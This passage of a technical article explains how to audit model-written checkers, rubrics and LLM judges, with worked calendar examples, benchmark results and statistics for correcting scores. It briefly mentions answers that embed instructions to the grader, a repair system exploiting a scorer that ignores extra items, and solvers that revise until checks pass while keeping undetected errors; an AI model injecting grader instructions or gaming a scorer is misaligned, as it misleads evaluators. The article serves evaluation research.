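1. Trace each constraint to the words that require it, then go through the problem and find a constraint for each requirement. The first pass finds invented constraints and the second finds omissions.
2. Run the checks on a known valid solution. If it fails, at least one check is wrong.
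3. Run them on valid solutions that differ in form or method.
4. Take a valid solution and break one requirement at a time. Each broken version should fail.
5. Remove each check in turn and repeat the tests. If no verdict changes, the tests have not shown that the check does anything.
6. Compare the results with those of a checker that accepts everything and one that rejects everything.

Some systems already automate parts of this. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, requires its generated rubrics to have at least one criterion for every explicit requirement in the prompt and to score an expert's work differently from deliberately worsened versions of it. For written answers, *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal questions, recommends testing with fake answers first. An empty answer, an off-topic answer and a copy of the facts should score near zero, and an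 answer that contains instructions to the grader should not score higher because of them.

The third step would have caught the Django checker that banned changes to `__init__.py`.

The audit should also record when a test could not run. *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a study of software written by agents, found that only 0.7% to 2.3% of the generated tests imposed an incorrect requirement. The software that ran the tests was a larger source of error, because it could not run one common type of test and reported every such test as failed. The researchers found out only when a coding agent rejected the resulting failure reports. Reporting "could not run" instead of "fail" would have avoided blaming the code.

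### Verifier4Verifier

Yin and colleagues graded model-written checkers by comparing them with reference checkers from existing benchmarks. Because the reference checkers had to be reliable, they audited them and the test cases with a procedure called Verifier4Verifier.

| Check | What it involves | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Run the checker on every test case and compare the verdict with the label | A bug in the checker or a wrong label |
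| Repeatability | Run it again on the same case from the same starting state | Verdicts that change by chance |
| Provenance | Link each verdict to the exact test case and version of the checker | Results from outdated files |
| Input-label consistency | Look for cases that give the checker identical information but have opposite labels | Cases that no checker could judge correctly |
| Trivial baselines | Try checkers that accept everything, reject everything, or accept only the reference solution | Test cases too weak to expose such checkers |
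| Mutation testing | Alter one check and run the test cases again | Checks that the test cases never exercise |

Yin and colleagues label each case when they construct it, before running any checker. If a label and the checker's verdict disagree, they go back to the task's requirements to find out which is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that either is right, since both may rest on the same misreading. The provenance check doesn't help detect a shared misreading, because it tracks files and doesn't trace a check to the words of the task.

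For mutation testing, the researchers made 1,410 alterations, such as removing a required check or making a condition always pass. Each alteration had to change the verdict on at least one test case, and a crash did not count as a change.

The audit led them to exclude 45 of the 267 tasks they started with:

- In 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.
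- In another Terminal-Bench task, the checker looked for a security alert in a web browser. If the browser failed to start, there was no alert, so the check passed.
- One more Terminal-Bench task gave opposite verdicts on the same solution in repeated runs.
- In five tool-calling tasks, the answer key contradicted the rules on leaving out optional inputs.
- In three software-repair tasks, the checker misread part of the test output and gave full credit when the report contained no tests, so a repair that changed nothing could pass.

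That is about one task in six, but most of the exclusions come from one fault in software that many tasks share. Outside Terminal-Bench, the audit excluded 8 of 230 tasks, or 3.5%. The other 222 passed all six checks.

### The calendar list with a shorter meeting

The constraint list that Parmar and colleagues published for Michelle, Steven and Jerry is short enough to check in full. It wrongly merges Jerry's last two busy blocks into one, from 15:30 to 17:00.

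If a one-hour meeting can start on the hour or half hour, there are 15 candidate start times, from 9:00 to 16:00. Only 14:30 is valid. The faulty list accepts 14:30 and rejects the rest, so all 15 verdicts are right and testing them doesn't reveal the error.

A half-hour meeting has 16 candidate start times, because it can also start at 16:30. Five are valid: 9:30, 12:30, 14:30, 15:00 and 16:00. The list correctly accepts the first four and rejects the 11 invalid times, but it also rejects 16:00, an error exposed by changing one number in the problem.

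| Checker | One hour: correct verdicts | Half hour: valid times accepted | Half hour: invalid times rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list with the merged block | 15 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 11 of 11 |
| Accepts only 14:30 | 15 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 11 of 11 |
| Rejects everything | 14 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 11 of 11 |
| Accepts everything | 1 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 11 |

The one-hour problem is a weak test even though it covers every candidate. It can't distinguish the constraint list from a checker that has memorised the answer, and a checker that rejects every candidate is right 93% of the time. The half-hour problem distinguishes all four checkers.

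Removing one check at a time shows why. The faulty list has ten busy blocks: one for Michelle, four for Steven and five for Jerry. In the one-hour problem, only four of them change a verdict when removed, all of them Jerry's. Removing Michelle's block leaves all 15 verdicts the same. In the half-hour problem, removing it allows a meeting at 11:00, when only she is busy.

Removing the merged block from the half-hour problem changes the verdicts on two meeting times, 16:00 and 16:30, from fail to pass. An auditor who checks the wording will find words that rule out 16:30 but none that rule out 16:00.

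Steven's four blocks don't change a verdict in either problem, because Jerry is busy whenever Steven is. To test them, the auditor can first remove Jerry's and Michelle's blocks. Each of Steven's blocks then decides the verdict on one half-hour slot, at 9:00, 11:30, 13:30 or 15:30. Yin and colleagues used the same method when one check hid the effect of another. They documented 87 such cases and counted them separately, since the altered check affects the verdict only when the other one is absent. A hidden check may still be worth keeping, because Steven's blocks would matter if Jerry dropped out of the meeting.

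Auditors can also alter a check instead of removing it. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), a study of formal specifications written by language models, alters them to be always true, always false, slightly shifted at a boundary, or reversed. It treats a specification as adequate only if the proof software rejects every altered version. In the calendar problem, a shifted boundary might forbid a meeting from starting at the moment one of Jerry's blocks ends. The one-hour problem would expose this change, because its valid meeting starts at 14:30, exactly when one of his blocks ends.

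The half-hour variation works because the gap missing from the list is also half an hour long. An auditor who doesn't know where the error is can look for variations in which every check determines at least one verdict. Each variation also needs correct labels, which take a few minutes to work out for a calendar but could take much longer for a trip or a proof.

### Setting a minimum standard for each checker

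A system can use a few labelled examples to decide which checkers to rely on. *SBCO* (Kulkarni, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a separate checker for each constraint, then writes a program that repairs plans when a checker reports a violation. The labels come from a benchmark's scoring software, which reports the constraints each plan breaks.

SBCO keeps a checker only if its precision is at least 0.80 and its recall at least 0.55. Precision is the share of reported violations that are real, and recall is the share of real violations that the checker reports. The lower minimum for recall makes sense for repair, because a missed violation leaves the plan unchanged, while a false alarm can lead the system to spoil a good plan.

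| Check | Precision | Recall | Meets both minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trip stays within budget | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| The hotel has the highest rating | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| There is reasonable time for transfers | 1.00 | 0.17 | No |
| A restaurant of the requested kind is nearby | 0.26 | 1.00 | No |
| The basket has no unnecessary products (simplest tasks) | 0.33 | 0.78 | No |

The best checkers look up a value or compare two numbers. The worst travel checkers need information missing from the data, such as the distance between a restaurant and an attraction, or an undisclosed limit in the scoring software, such as how much transfer time is "reasonable".

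A checker can meet the minimum precision and still reject many good plans, because precision also depends on how many plans are wrong. Suppose a checker only just meets both minimums on 100 plans. If 20 plans break the constraint, it catches 11 of them and wrongly flags about 3 of the 80 good plans, or 3%. If 80 plans break it, the checker catches 44 and wrongly flags 11 of the 20 good plans, or 55%. An audit should therefore also report the false-rejection rate. SBCO's final travel program acted only on checkers with a precision of at least 0.98, perhaps because 0.80 was too lenient for repair.

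With GPT-5.4-mini as the planner, SBCO raised the average score on travel tasks from 76 to 84 and on shopping tasks from 83 to 94. The share of tasks with a completely correct solution rose from 28% to 30% for travel and from 50% to 79% for shopping. These results include the tasks SBCO learned from, but scores on the remaining tasks were similar. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute 86% of the gains to checkers with high precision and recall, but they don't report results without the minimum standards, so the effect of the standards is unknown.

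The shopping results also show a risk in learning from a scorer. The benchmark's match score doesn't penalise unnecessary products, so SBCO's repair program added missing items and never removed any, even though a shopper would care about the extra items. Before using a scorer's outputs as labels, an auditor should test the scorer too, for example with a basket that contains everything in the shop.

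### Revising checkers from their mistakes

Labelled examples can also show what to change in a faulty checker. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, start with several sets of Python checks written by a language model. They run these on labelled outputs and repeat the following steps:

1. Choose a promising set of checks and collect up to ten wrong outputs that it accepts and ten correct outputs that it rejects.
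2. Ask a model to identify the loopholes and excessive restrictions behind these mistakes.
3. Ask the model for up to three revised sets, then score each one on all the labelled outputs.

After 20 rounds, the system returns the set with the best score, which contains between one and six checks. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 for a perfect checker. With GPT-5.4 writing and revising the checks, the results were:

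| Benchmark | Labelled outputs | Best constant verdict | First version | Final version | Another model's outputs, first version | Another model's outputs, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 50.1 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 182 | 37.9 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 43.9 | 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench (tool use) | 240 | 38.1 | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
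| IFBench (following instructions) | 300 | 39.5 | 28.5 | 42.6 | 25.1 | 37.1 |

The third column gives the F1 score of a checker that always accepts or always rejects, whichever scores higher. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka don't report this score, but it can be calculated from the share of correct outputs if their published figures average the F1 scores for correct and wrong outputs. Several published figures match this calculation to the last digit. For example, the first AIME checks have the same score as a checker that rejects everything.

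The comparison makes some gains look less impressive. On IFBench, GPT-5.4's final checks score only about 3 points above a constant verdict. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the IFBench score rose from 25.7, the score for accepting everything, to 39.5, the score for rejecting everything, so the revisions may have replaced one useless checker with another. On the other three benchmarks, GPT-5.4's final checks score at least 41 points above a constant verdict.

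The scores in the "Final version" column are probably too high, because the system revised and scored its checks on the same outputs, and the scores come from the best of 27 settings. The last two columns provide a partial test, showing the results of using the same checks, without further changes, on answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Most of the gains remain in mathematics and programming, but they disappear in tool use. This test uses the same problems, so it doesn't show how the checks would perform on new ones.

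The best AIME checker also needs a field called "reference_answer", which a new problem doesn't have. It extracts the final answer and compares it with that field. This is a sensible way to reproduce the labels, but it is close to ordinary answer matching and can't replace an answer key.

Letting GPT-4.1 call the learned checks as tools before answering raised its accuracy from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench and from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME, where the gain was four problems out of 60. Accuracy on the other two benchmarks rose by 3.9 and 1.6 points.

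### Checking a rubric against a trusted answer

A trusted answer can show that a constraint set is too strict, even when there are no other labelled examples. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use trusted answers this way for questions about images. A model writes a rubric that separates essential criteria from additional ones. Before finishing, it must confirm that the trusted answer satisfies every essential criterion. Under the prompt, any essential criterion that the answer fails counts as incorrect or unnecessary.

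Yu and colleagues used the resulting rubrics to train a model on three sets of questions. Its average score on 15 benchmarks rose from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 when they rewarded only the final answer. They did not test the trusted-answer check separately from the system's changes to how criteria are scored and combined. The model that writes the rubric also does the checking, so it may miss its own mistakes.

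Testing with only one trusted answer can easily miss a constraint that is too strict. In the half-hour calendar problem, the merged block rejects 16:00 but accepts the other four valid times, so an auditor would find the error only if the trusted answer happened to be 16:00. Testing five different valid answers is far more useful here than testing five ways of writing "14:30".

Checking a trusted answer also can't reveal a missing constraint, because removing a constraint never makes a valid solution fail. To find omissions, an auditor needs wrong solutions. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates them in two ways. In the first, a model writes a deliberately weak response whose defects the rubric might not cover, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric looks for them. In the second, a model tries to satisfy every criterion, and the reviewer looks for anything still missing.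 The system turns these findings into new criteria.

Rubricon then removes criteria that seem to reward the wrong thing. It compares responses from a strong model and a weak one, and drops a criterion if the weak model's pass rate is more than 10 percentage points higher. This needs no human labels, but it relies on the strong model giving better responses, so it could remove a criterion that catches a mistake typical of strong models.

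On five benchmarks, Rubricon's rankings of model responses agreed with rankings from expert-written rubrics 9% more closely than the best competing method's did. That figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much each test contributes. Tkachenko and colleagues also measured the quality of open-ended responses, where a slightly wrong ranking does less harm than a false verdict on a hard requirement.

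### How many labelled cases are enough

An audit of one calendar can try every start time, but estimating how often a constraint agent makes mistakes on new problems requires a sample. The sample needs enough valid solutions to estimate the false-rejection rate and enough invalid ones to estimate the false-acceptance rate.

A checker's average error rate can hide a much higher rate on one type of output. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit of a checker for scientific computing tasks, using 400 valid outputs and 800 invalid ones. The checker rejected only six valid outputs (1.5%), but all six were among the 24 valid outputs that described shapes, so its false-rejection rate for that type was 25%.

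With only 24 cases, the 25% figure is imprecise. For an observed rate *p* in *n* independent cases, a standard 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.25 and *n* = 24, the interval is (0.330 ± 0.191)/1.160, or 12% to 45%. The audit shows that the checker has a problem with shapes, but it doesn't establish whether the checker rejects one valid output in eight or nearly half of them.

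To plan an audit, we can estimate the number of cases needed for a margin of error *m*:

*n* ≈ 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

If the error rate is around 20%, about 60 cases give a margin of error of 10 percentage points, so 60 valid and 60 invalid solutions are a reasonable minimum for a rough estimate. Halving the margin to 5 points takes about four times as many cases, or about 250 of each.

Even if a checker accepts every valid solution in a small sample, that is only weak evidence that it rarely rejects valid solutions. If it accepts all *n* of them, the 95% upper limit on its false-rejection rate is roughly 3/*n* for large samples. That limit is 0.8% for the 376 outputs above, while the exact limit for ten solutions is 26%. In the earlier repair example, a solver that is right 95% of the time benefits only if its checks reject fewer than about 5% of correct solutions. Showing this with 95%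 confidence takes at least 59 valid solutions, all of which must pass.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but several solutions to the same problem usually aren't. In VerifierBench's banking task, for example, all nine false rejections came from one mistake. The scientific audit averaged four valid outputs per task, so its 24 shape outputs may come from only about six tasks. If so, the true uncertainty is wider than 12% to 45%. Sixty problems with one valid solution each would give a better estimate of a constraint agent's error rate than six problems with ten each.

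## When generated constraints can replace a reference answer

A constraint set can replace a reference answer if it accepts every correct solution and rejects every wrong one. Even a perfect constraint agent can't always write such a set, because some problems don't state what makes an answer correct.

| Type of problem | Example | What passing the constraints shows | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
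| Any valid solution will do | Find an hour when three people are free | The solution is correct | Nothing |
| The best solution | Meet as many friends as possible | The solution is feasible | Proof that no other solution is better |
| An object with stated properties | Find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 2,047 | The solution is correct | Nothing, though some such objects may not exist |
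| One unknown answer | Choose the energy difference that separates two quantum states | The answer has a suitable form | The calculation |
| A proof | Show that no larger *k* is possible | The proof is valid, if a proof checker accepts it | A formal statement that matches the problem |

### Valid plans and best plans

A scheduling problem usually states everything that makes a solution valid. A meeting for Michelle, Steven and Jerry is acceptable if and only if it meets the fourteen constraints, so a stored answer would add nothing. The same is true of the trip to Budapest, Reykjavik, Milan and Porto once the traveller has said how to count days.

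On large problems, however, even a small error rate per constraint can cause many correct solutions to be rejected. One family of project-scheduling problems in *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) has an average of 740 constraints per problem. If each of 740 checks wrongly rejected only 0.1% of correct schedules, and the errors were independent, about 52% of correct schedules would fail. *SCHEDBench* avoids this risk by taking its constraints from structured records in established scheduling libraries, but a constraint agent would have to recover them from the text.

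SCHEDBench also scores feasibility and optimality separately. Its 1,132 problems describe factory jobs, projects, university timetables and nurses' shifts in plain English. Software tests whether a schedule is feasible, then compares its length or penalty with the best known value, which is a proven optimum for some of the problems. GPT-5.5 produced a feasible schedule for 55.9% of the problems, and the average across the thirteen models tested was 15.2%.

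When the user wants the best solution, a checker has to show that no better one exists. Sometimes a simple bound is enough. If three jobs need the same machine for two, three and four hours, no schedule can finish in under nine hours, so a valid nine-hour schedule is optimal. A valid ten-hour schedule may or may not be optimal, because the other constraints might force an idle hour.

A solver can settle some of the remaining cases by searching for a better plan. If a plan includes meetings with two friends, the solver can look for one that includes three, and a proof that none exists shows that the original plan is optimal. In the San Francisco problem with John, Joseph and Andrew, the proof is short because Joseph's hours clash with Andrew's, so nobody can meet all three. On larger problems, the solver may run out of time without an answer. The user may then prefer to replace the objective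 with a fixed target, such as "finish within ten hours", which is an ordinary constraint.

### One unknown answer

Most science and mathematics questions have one correct answer, which isn't given in the problem statement. In PlanGEN's quantum question, a constraint agent can require an energy in electronvolts, but all four options satisfy that. It can also require the energy gap to exceed ħ divided by the shorter lifetime. Only option D satisfies this, but to write that constraint the agent has to make a second attempt at the problem. If it chooses the wrong formula, it may reject the right answer.

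Some answers are easier to check than to find. In the equation that VeriMAP's planner checked with Python, one substitution confirms that *x* = 2 is not a solution for any value of *a*. Showing that no other number has this property requires further reasoning. The Python check had already ruled out −2, and for any other *x*, the bracket that multiplies *a* is not zero, so some value of *a* makes the equation true.

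Researchers have built benchmarks of unsolved problems around this difference. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems of three kinds:

- Find an exact formula for a quantity that mathematicians can already calculate to many decimal places. The checker compares the formula's value with the known digits.
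- Find an object that improves on the best one known, which may not be optimal.
- Find an object with specified properties that nobody has found before. The checker tests each property.

*Open Problems*, from the research group Epoch AI, takes a similar approach, with a program written specially for each problem. Epoch AI describes these programs as labour-intensive for mathematicians to write. The programs can check a solution without a reference answer, but a constraint agent would have to match the mathematicians' expert work.

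*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that such problems cover only a small part of research mathematics. A program can confirm that a proposed object works, but if no such object exists, no submission can pass. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its open problems are unsolvable in the required form. Even in the first kind of HorizonMath problem, a solver could copy the known digits into its "formula", so HorizonMath uses a language-model judge to reject such answers.

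Proof checking avoids the one-sidedness, since a proof can establish that an object doesn't exist. *FrontierMath Erdős* states each conjecture in Lean and accepts any proof that passes the checking software. The Lean statement may still not match the original conjecture. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), another collection of problems in Lean, includes easy special cases to catch such mismatches. If someone disproves a case that mathematicians know to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong. A constraint agent could use the same test on its own formal statements.

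Without a proof or a decisive check, only weaker evidence is available. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) lists three common substitutes: the answer that most attempts agree on, a score from a model trained to predict quality, and the verdict of a language-model judge. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), small judges had high error rates when they had no reference answer. Nie and colleagues could not measure the accuracy of their checks on unsolved questions, so they tested the checks on other hard questions with known answers.

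### The answers RunAgent's key got wrong

Constraints have a clear advantage over a stored answer when a problem has several solutions. RunAgent's score of 81.1% on the calendar problems counts only answers that matched the stored ones. Srivastava and colleagues inspected the 188 answers that didn't match and found that 51 were correct, which raised the accuracy to 86.2%. Comparing against stored answers had therefore marked 51 of 862 correct answers, or 5.9%, as wrong.

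Srivastava and colleagues noticed an unusually low score on the simplest problems, which involve two people and one day, and attributed it to these problems having multiple valid answers. That is plausible, because two people with few meetings share many free slots.

Srivastava and colleagues don't explain how they decided in their recount that the 51 answers were correct. The count may depend on whether they treated "earliest availability", a phrase Zheng and colleagues added to some problems, as a requirement or a preference. The 86.2% also can't be compared with PlanGEN's 60.7%, because nobody recounted PlanGEN's mismatches.

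A constraint set would help most with NATURAL PLAN's meeting problems, which Srivastava and colleagues left out because each has many correct answers. A checker could accept any feasible schedule with the maximum number of friends met, regardless of order or exact times. It would still need that maximum as a reference, but one number restricts the answer much less than a complete plan does.

### Human-written and generated rubrics

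Many requests, such as law exam questions, have no definite set of correct answers. *SoK*, the review of legal grading, notes that no answer key can list every acceptable answer, and that under German law an examiner may not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. Examiners also may not penalise the same error twice when later steps depend on it. A list of separate constraints could easily penalise an early mistake more than once, because that mistake may break several of them. *SoK* found no automatic grader that researchers had tested on either point.

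*RubricBench* measures how well models write criteria for open-ended requests. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses, each labeled with the one people prefer. The researchers selected difficult pairs, such as those where the worse response is longer or better formatted. For each request, two experts independently wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a senior reviewer combined the lists. The experts didn't see the responses, so they worked from the same information as a constraint agent.

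The researchers then gave the same judge no rubric, a rubric it had written itself, or the human one. The table shows how often it chose the preferred response:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
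| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Self-generated rubrics helped every judge, by 19 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2 to 7 points for the others. Human rubrics added about 26 points more on average. Generating more rubrics didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two criteria from each human rubric.

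Depending on the method, the generated rubrics included only 26% to 54% of the criteria that experts considered essential, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the experts' list. *RubricBench* calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, but that term is too strong because a criterion can be reasonable without being one of the few an expert chose.

One request reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It gives no interest rate, so the human rubric requires the response to ask for one. The generated rubric instead checks the arithmetic, so it favours a response that invents a rate of 3%.

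*RubricBench* tests preferences between responses, not plans. The preferred response in a pair may still contain errors, and the other may be acceptable. The benchmark's 26-point gap therefore doesn't measure how often a constraint agent would misjudge a calendar, whose requirements are explicit. The gap is better evidence about requests with unstated expectations.

### Learning criteria from preferences

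*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) nearly closed the gap by learning criteria from examples, starting with about 36,600 pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. For each pair, a model proposed criteria to distinguish the better response from the worse one. The system combined these into a shared bank and learned how much weight to give each criterion and which ones to use for a given request.

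It then looked for pairs that the bank judged wrongly or with little confidence, had a model write more responses that were plausible but worse, and added criteria to tell them apart. The name comes from support vectors, the borderline examples that set the boundary of a standard type of classifier. For a new request, the system selects six criteria without seeing the responses.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this method chose the preferred response in 82.8% of RubricBench's pairs, compared with 83.1% for human rubrics and 59.0% for self-generated ones. The same bank also worked with four other judges, and the average across all five was 80.6%. In this study, self-generated rubrics reached 57.3% on average, compared with 57.4% for no rubric. They lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, although *RubricBench* reports a gain for the same model, so the benefit seems to depend on how the rubrics are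 written.

The result is impressive, but the system still depends on human judgement because it replaces a human rubric for each request with thousands of human preferences collected in advance. HelpSteer3 is also a source of RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the system may still have learned the tastes of the same group of annotators.

The method is also hard to transfer to constraint checking. It depends heavily on weights, and accuracy fell to 64.3% when Sun and colleagues weighted the six selected criteria equally, but a hard requirement can't be outweighed. A general bank of criteria also won't contain constraints specific to one problem, such as Jerry's 10:00 meeting. In one case, where a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, a list of suggestions ranked above the rewritten statement because none of the learned criteria covered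 whether the response had done the task.

### Correcting a benchmark score

If a checker's error rates are known, a benchmark can correct for them. If *p* is the share of problems that a model solves, *r* the checker's false-rejection rate and *f* its false-acceptance rate, the share that passes is:

*q* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The checkers that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Yin and colleagues accepted 67.4% of correct solutions and 5.4% of wrong ones. For a model that is right half the time, checkers with these rates would report:

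0.5 × 67.4% + 0.5 × 5.4% = 36.4%

Solving the first equation for *p* recovers the true accuracy:

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(1 − *r* − *f*) = (0.364 − 0.054)/(0.674 − 0.054) = 0.50

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges.

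The correction also increases uncertainty, because it divides by 0.62 in this example. With 1,000 solutions, the 36.4% has a margin of error of about 3 points before the correction and 5 points after it. The error rates are also estimates, and if they come from 60 correct and 60 wrong solutions, the total margin is about 12 points.

A checker with these rates would be a poor replacement for the calendar key. It would put RunAgent's accuracy at 58.8%, much further from the recounted 86.2% than the key's 81.1%. Calendar constraints are simpler than most VerifierBench tasks, so a constraint agent should do better. But even if it never accepted a wrong answer, it would have to reject fewer than 5.9% of correct ones to beat the key.

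### When error rates differ between models

The correction can mislead when the checker treats two models differently. In this example, model B is better than model A, but it often uses valid methods that the checker doesn't recognise:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Correct solutions accepted | 67.4% | 57.4% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Reported accuracy | 36.4% | 34.0% |
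| Corrected with model A's rates | 50.0% | 46.1% |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 50.0% | 55.0% |

B trails A by 2.4 points in the uncorrected scores, and correcting both scores with A's error rates widens the gap to 3.9 points. The order is right only when A's and B's scores are each corrected with their own error rates.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case where a judge ranked two models in the wrong order, using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The usual correction, which applies one set of error rates to both models, widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's.

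The comparison was still inconclusive with separate error rates. The estimated difference was close to zero, with an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The interval was this wide because the judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers, so the correction divided by a number near zero.

New versions of the same system can cause the same problem. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with test results for 35 coding agents, including 20 pairs of successive versions. Correcting a new version's score with error rates measured on the old version increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges also accepted a larger share of stronger agents' failed repairs, even on the same tasks, so error rates measured on an old model may be too low for a better one.

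In a separate customer-service test, one of Li's judges reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that didn't affect the official score. A generated constraint that forbids a permitted method could have the same effect, because it lowers the score of whichever model uses that method more often.

Fiedler and Li both studied language-model judges that did not use generated constraint lists. Running constraints as code would remove random variation in the verdicts, but the same code can still reject one model's correct solutions more often than another's.

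### What a pass means

The chance that an accepted solution is correct depends on how many solutions were correct before the check. With the same error rates as before:

| Correct before checking | Correct among solutions that pass | Correct among solutions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 26% |
| 10% | 58% | 4% |
| 1% | 11% | 0.3% |

If 500 of 1,000 solutions are correct, the checker passes 337 correct ones and 27 wrong ones. If only 100 are correct, it passes about 67 correct ones and 49 wrong ones. The checker's error rates are the same in both cases, but more wrong solutions pass in the second because there are 900 of them instead of 500.

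A pass is therefore least informative on problems the solver rarely gets right, which are often the ones users most want checked. It is also less informative after repeated repairs, because a solver that revises until it passes tends to keep the errors its checks can't detect, as VeriMAP did on competition mathematics. The 5.4% comes from a fixed set of wrong solutions, so it doesn't reflect this effect.

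### Four uses

Ranking models doesn't require an accurate score for each one. If the checker in this example has the same error rates on both models, it shrinks the difference between their scores to 62% of its true size but keeps the order. To find out whether the rates are the same, an evaluator needs to label a sample of each model's current solutions, preferably to the same problems. Those labels then provide most of the evidence for the ranking. In Li's study, with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts to the labels narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%. If the interval for the difference between the models includes zero, the evaluator should report that the order is unresolved.

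A published accuracy figure needs more care. Fiedler recommends reporting whether the score is corrected, where the labels came from, both error rates and their confidence intervals. Fiedler's most dependable method starts from the labelled solutions and uses the checker only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

corrected accuracy = labelled accuracy + λ × (pass rate on all solutions − pass rate on labelled solutions)

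The weight λ depends on how informative the checker is, and falls to zero if the checker is useless. Suppose an evaluator labels 100 of a model's 1,000 solutions and finds 48 correct. The checker passes 35 of those 100 and 36.4% of all the solutions. With the error rates above, λ is about 0.67, so the corrected accuracy is 48% + 0.67 × 1.4%, or about 49%. In the biology example, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

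Discarding checkers that reject a known valid solution also helps. For a model that is right half the time, the uncorrected score would be about 52.5% with the GPT-6 Astra checkers left after excluding those that rejected everything. That score would cover only the tasks whose checkers remain. The evaluator would also need one valid solution per task, so this doesn't fully remove the need for reference answers.

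For training data, false acceptances are usually worse than false rejections because they teach the model to repeat mistakes. When a tenth of the solutions are correct, 42% of those accepted with one check are wrong. If a second checker has the same error rates and makes independent errors, requiring solutions to pass both reduces this to about 5%. However, two checks keep only 45% of the correct solutions, compared with 67% for one. The improvement would be smaller if the checkers shared errors.

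Developers should also check the rejected solutions, because a checker that always rejects a valid method removes that method from the training data. They should compare accepted and rejected solutions by task and method, and look closely at any task where nothing passes. They can also leave out problems that the solver almost never gets right, because most of the solutions accepted for those problems will be wrong even if the checker is accurate.

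Average error rates are little help in judging a particular constraint list, so the person responsible for accepting a single high-stakes plan should audit its list and settle any ambiguity with whoever made the request. A failed check is a reason to inspect both the plan and the constraint, because when the solver is right half the time, about a quarter of rejected solutions are correct.

Passing the generated constraints shouldn't be the final decision. Experts write Epoch AI's verification programs for individual problems, yet *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that an accepted solution counts towards the main results only after a mathematician confirms it. A person with the relevant knowledge should likewise approve the plan for an expensive trip or a safety-critical schedule before anyone acts on it.
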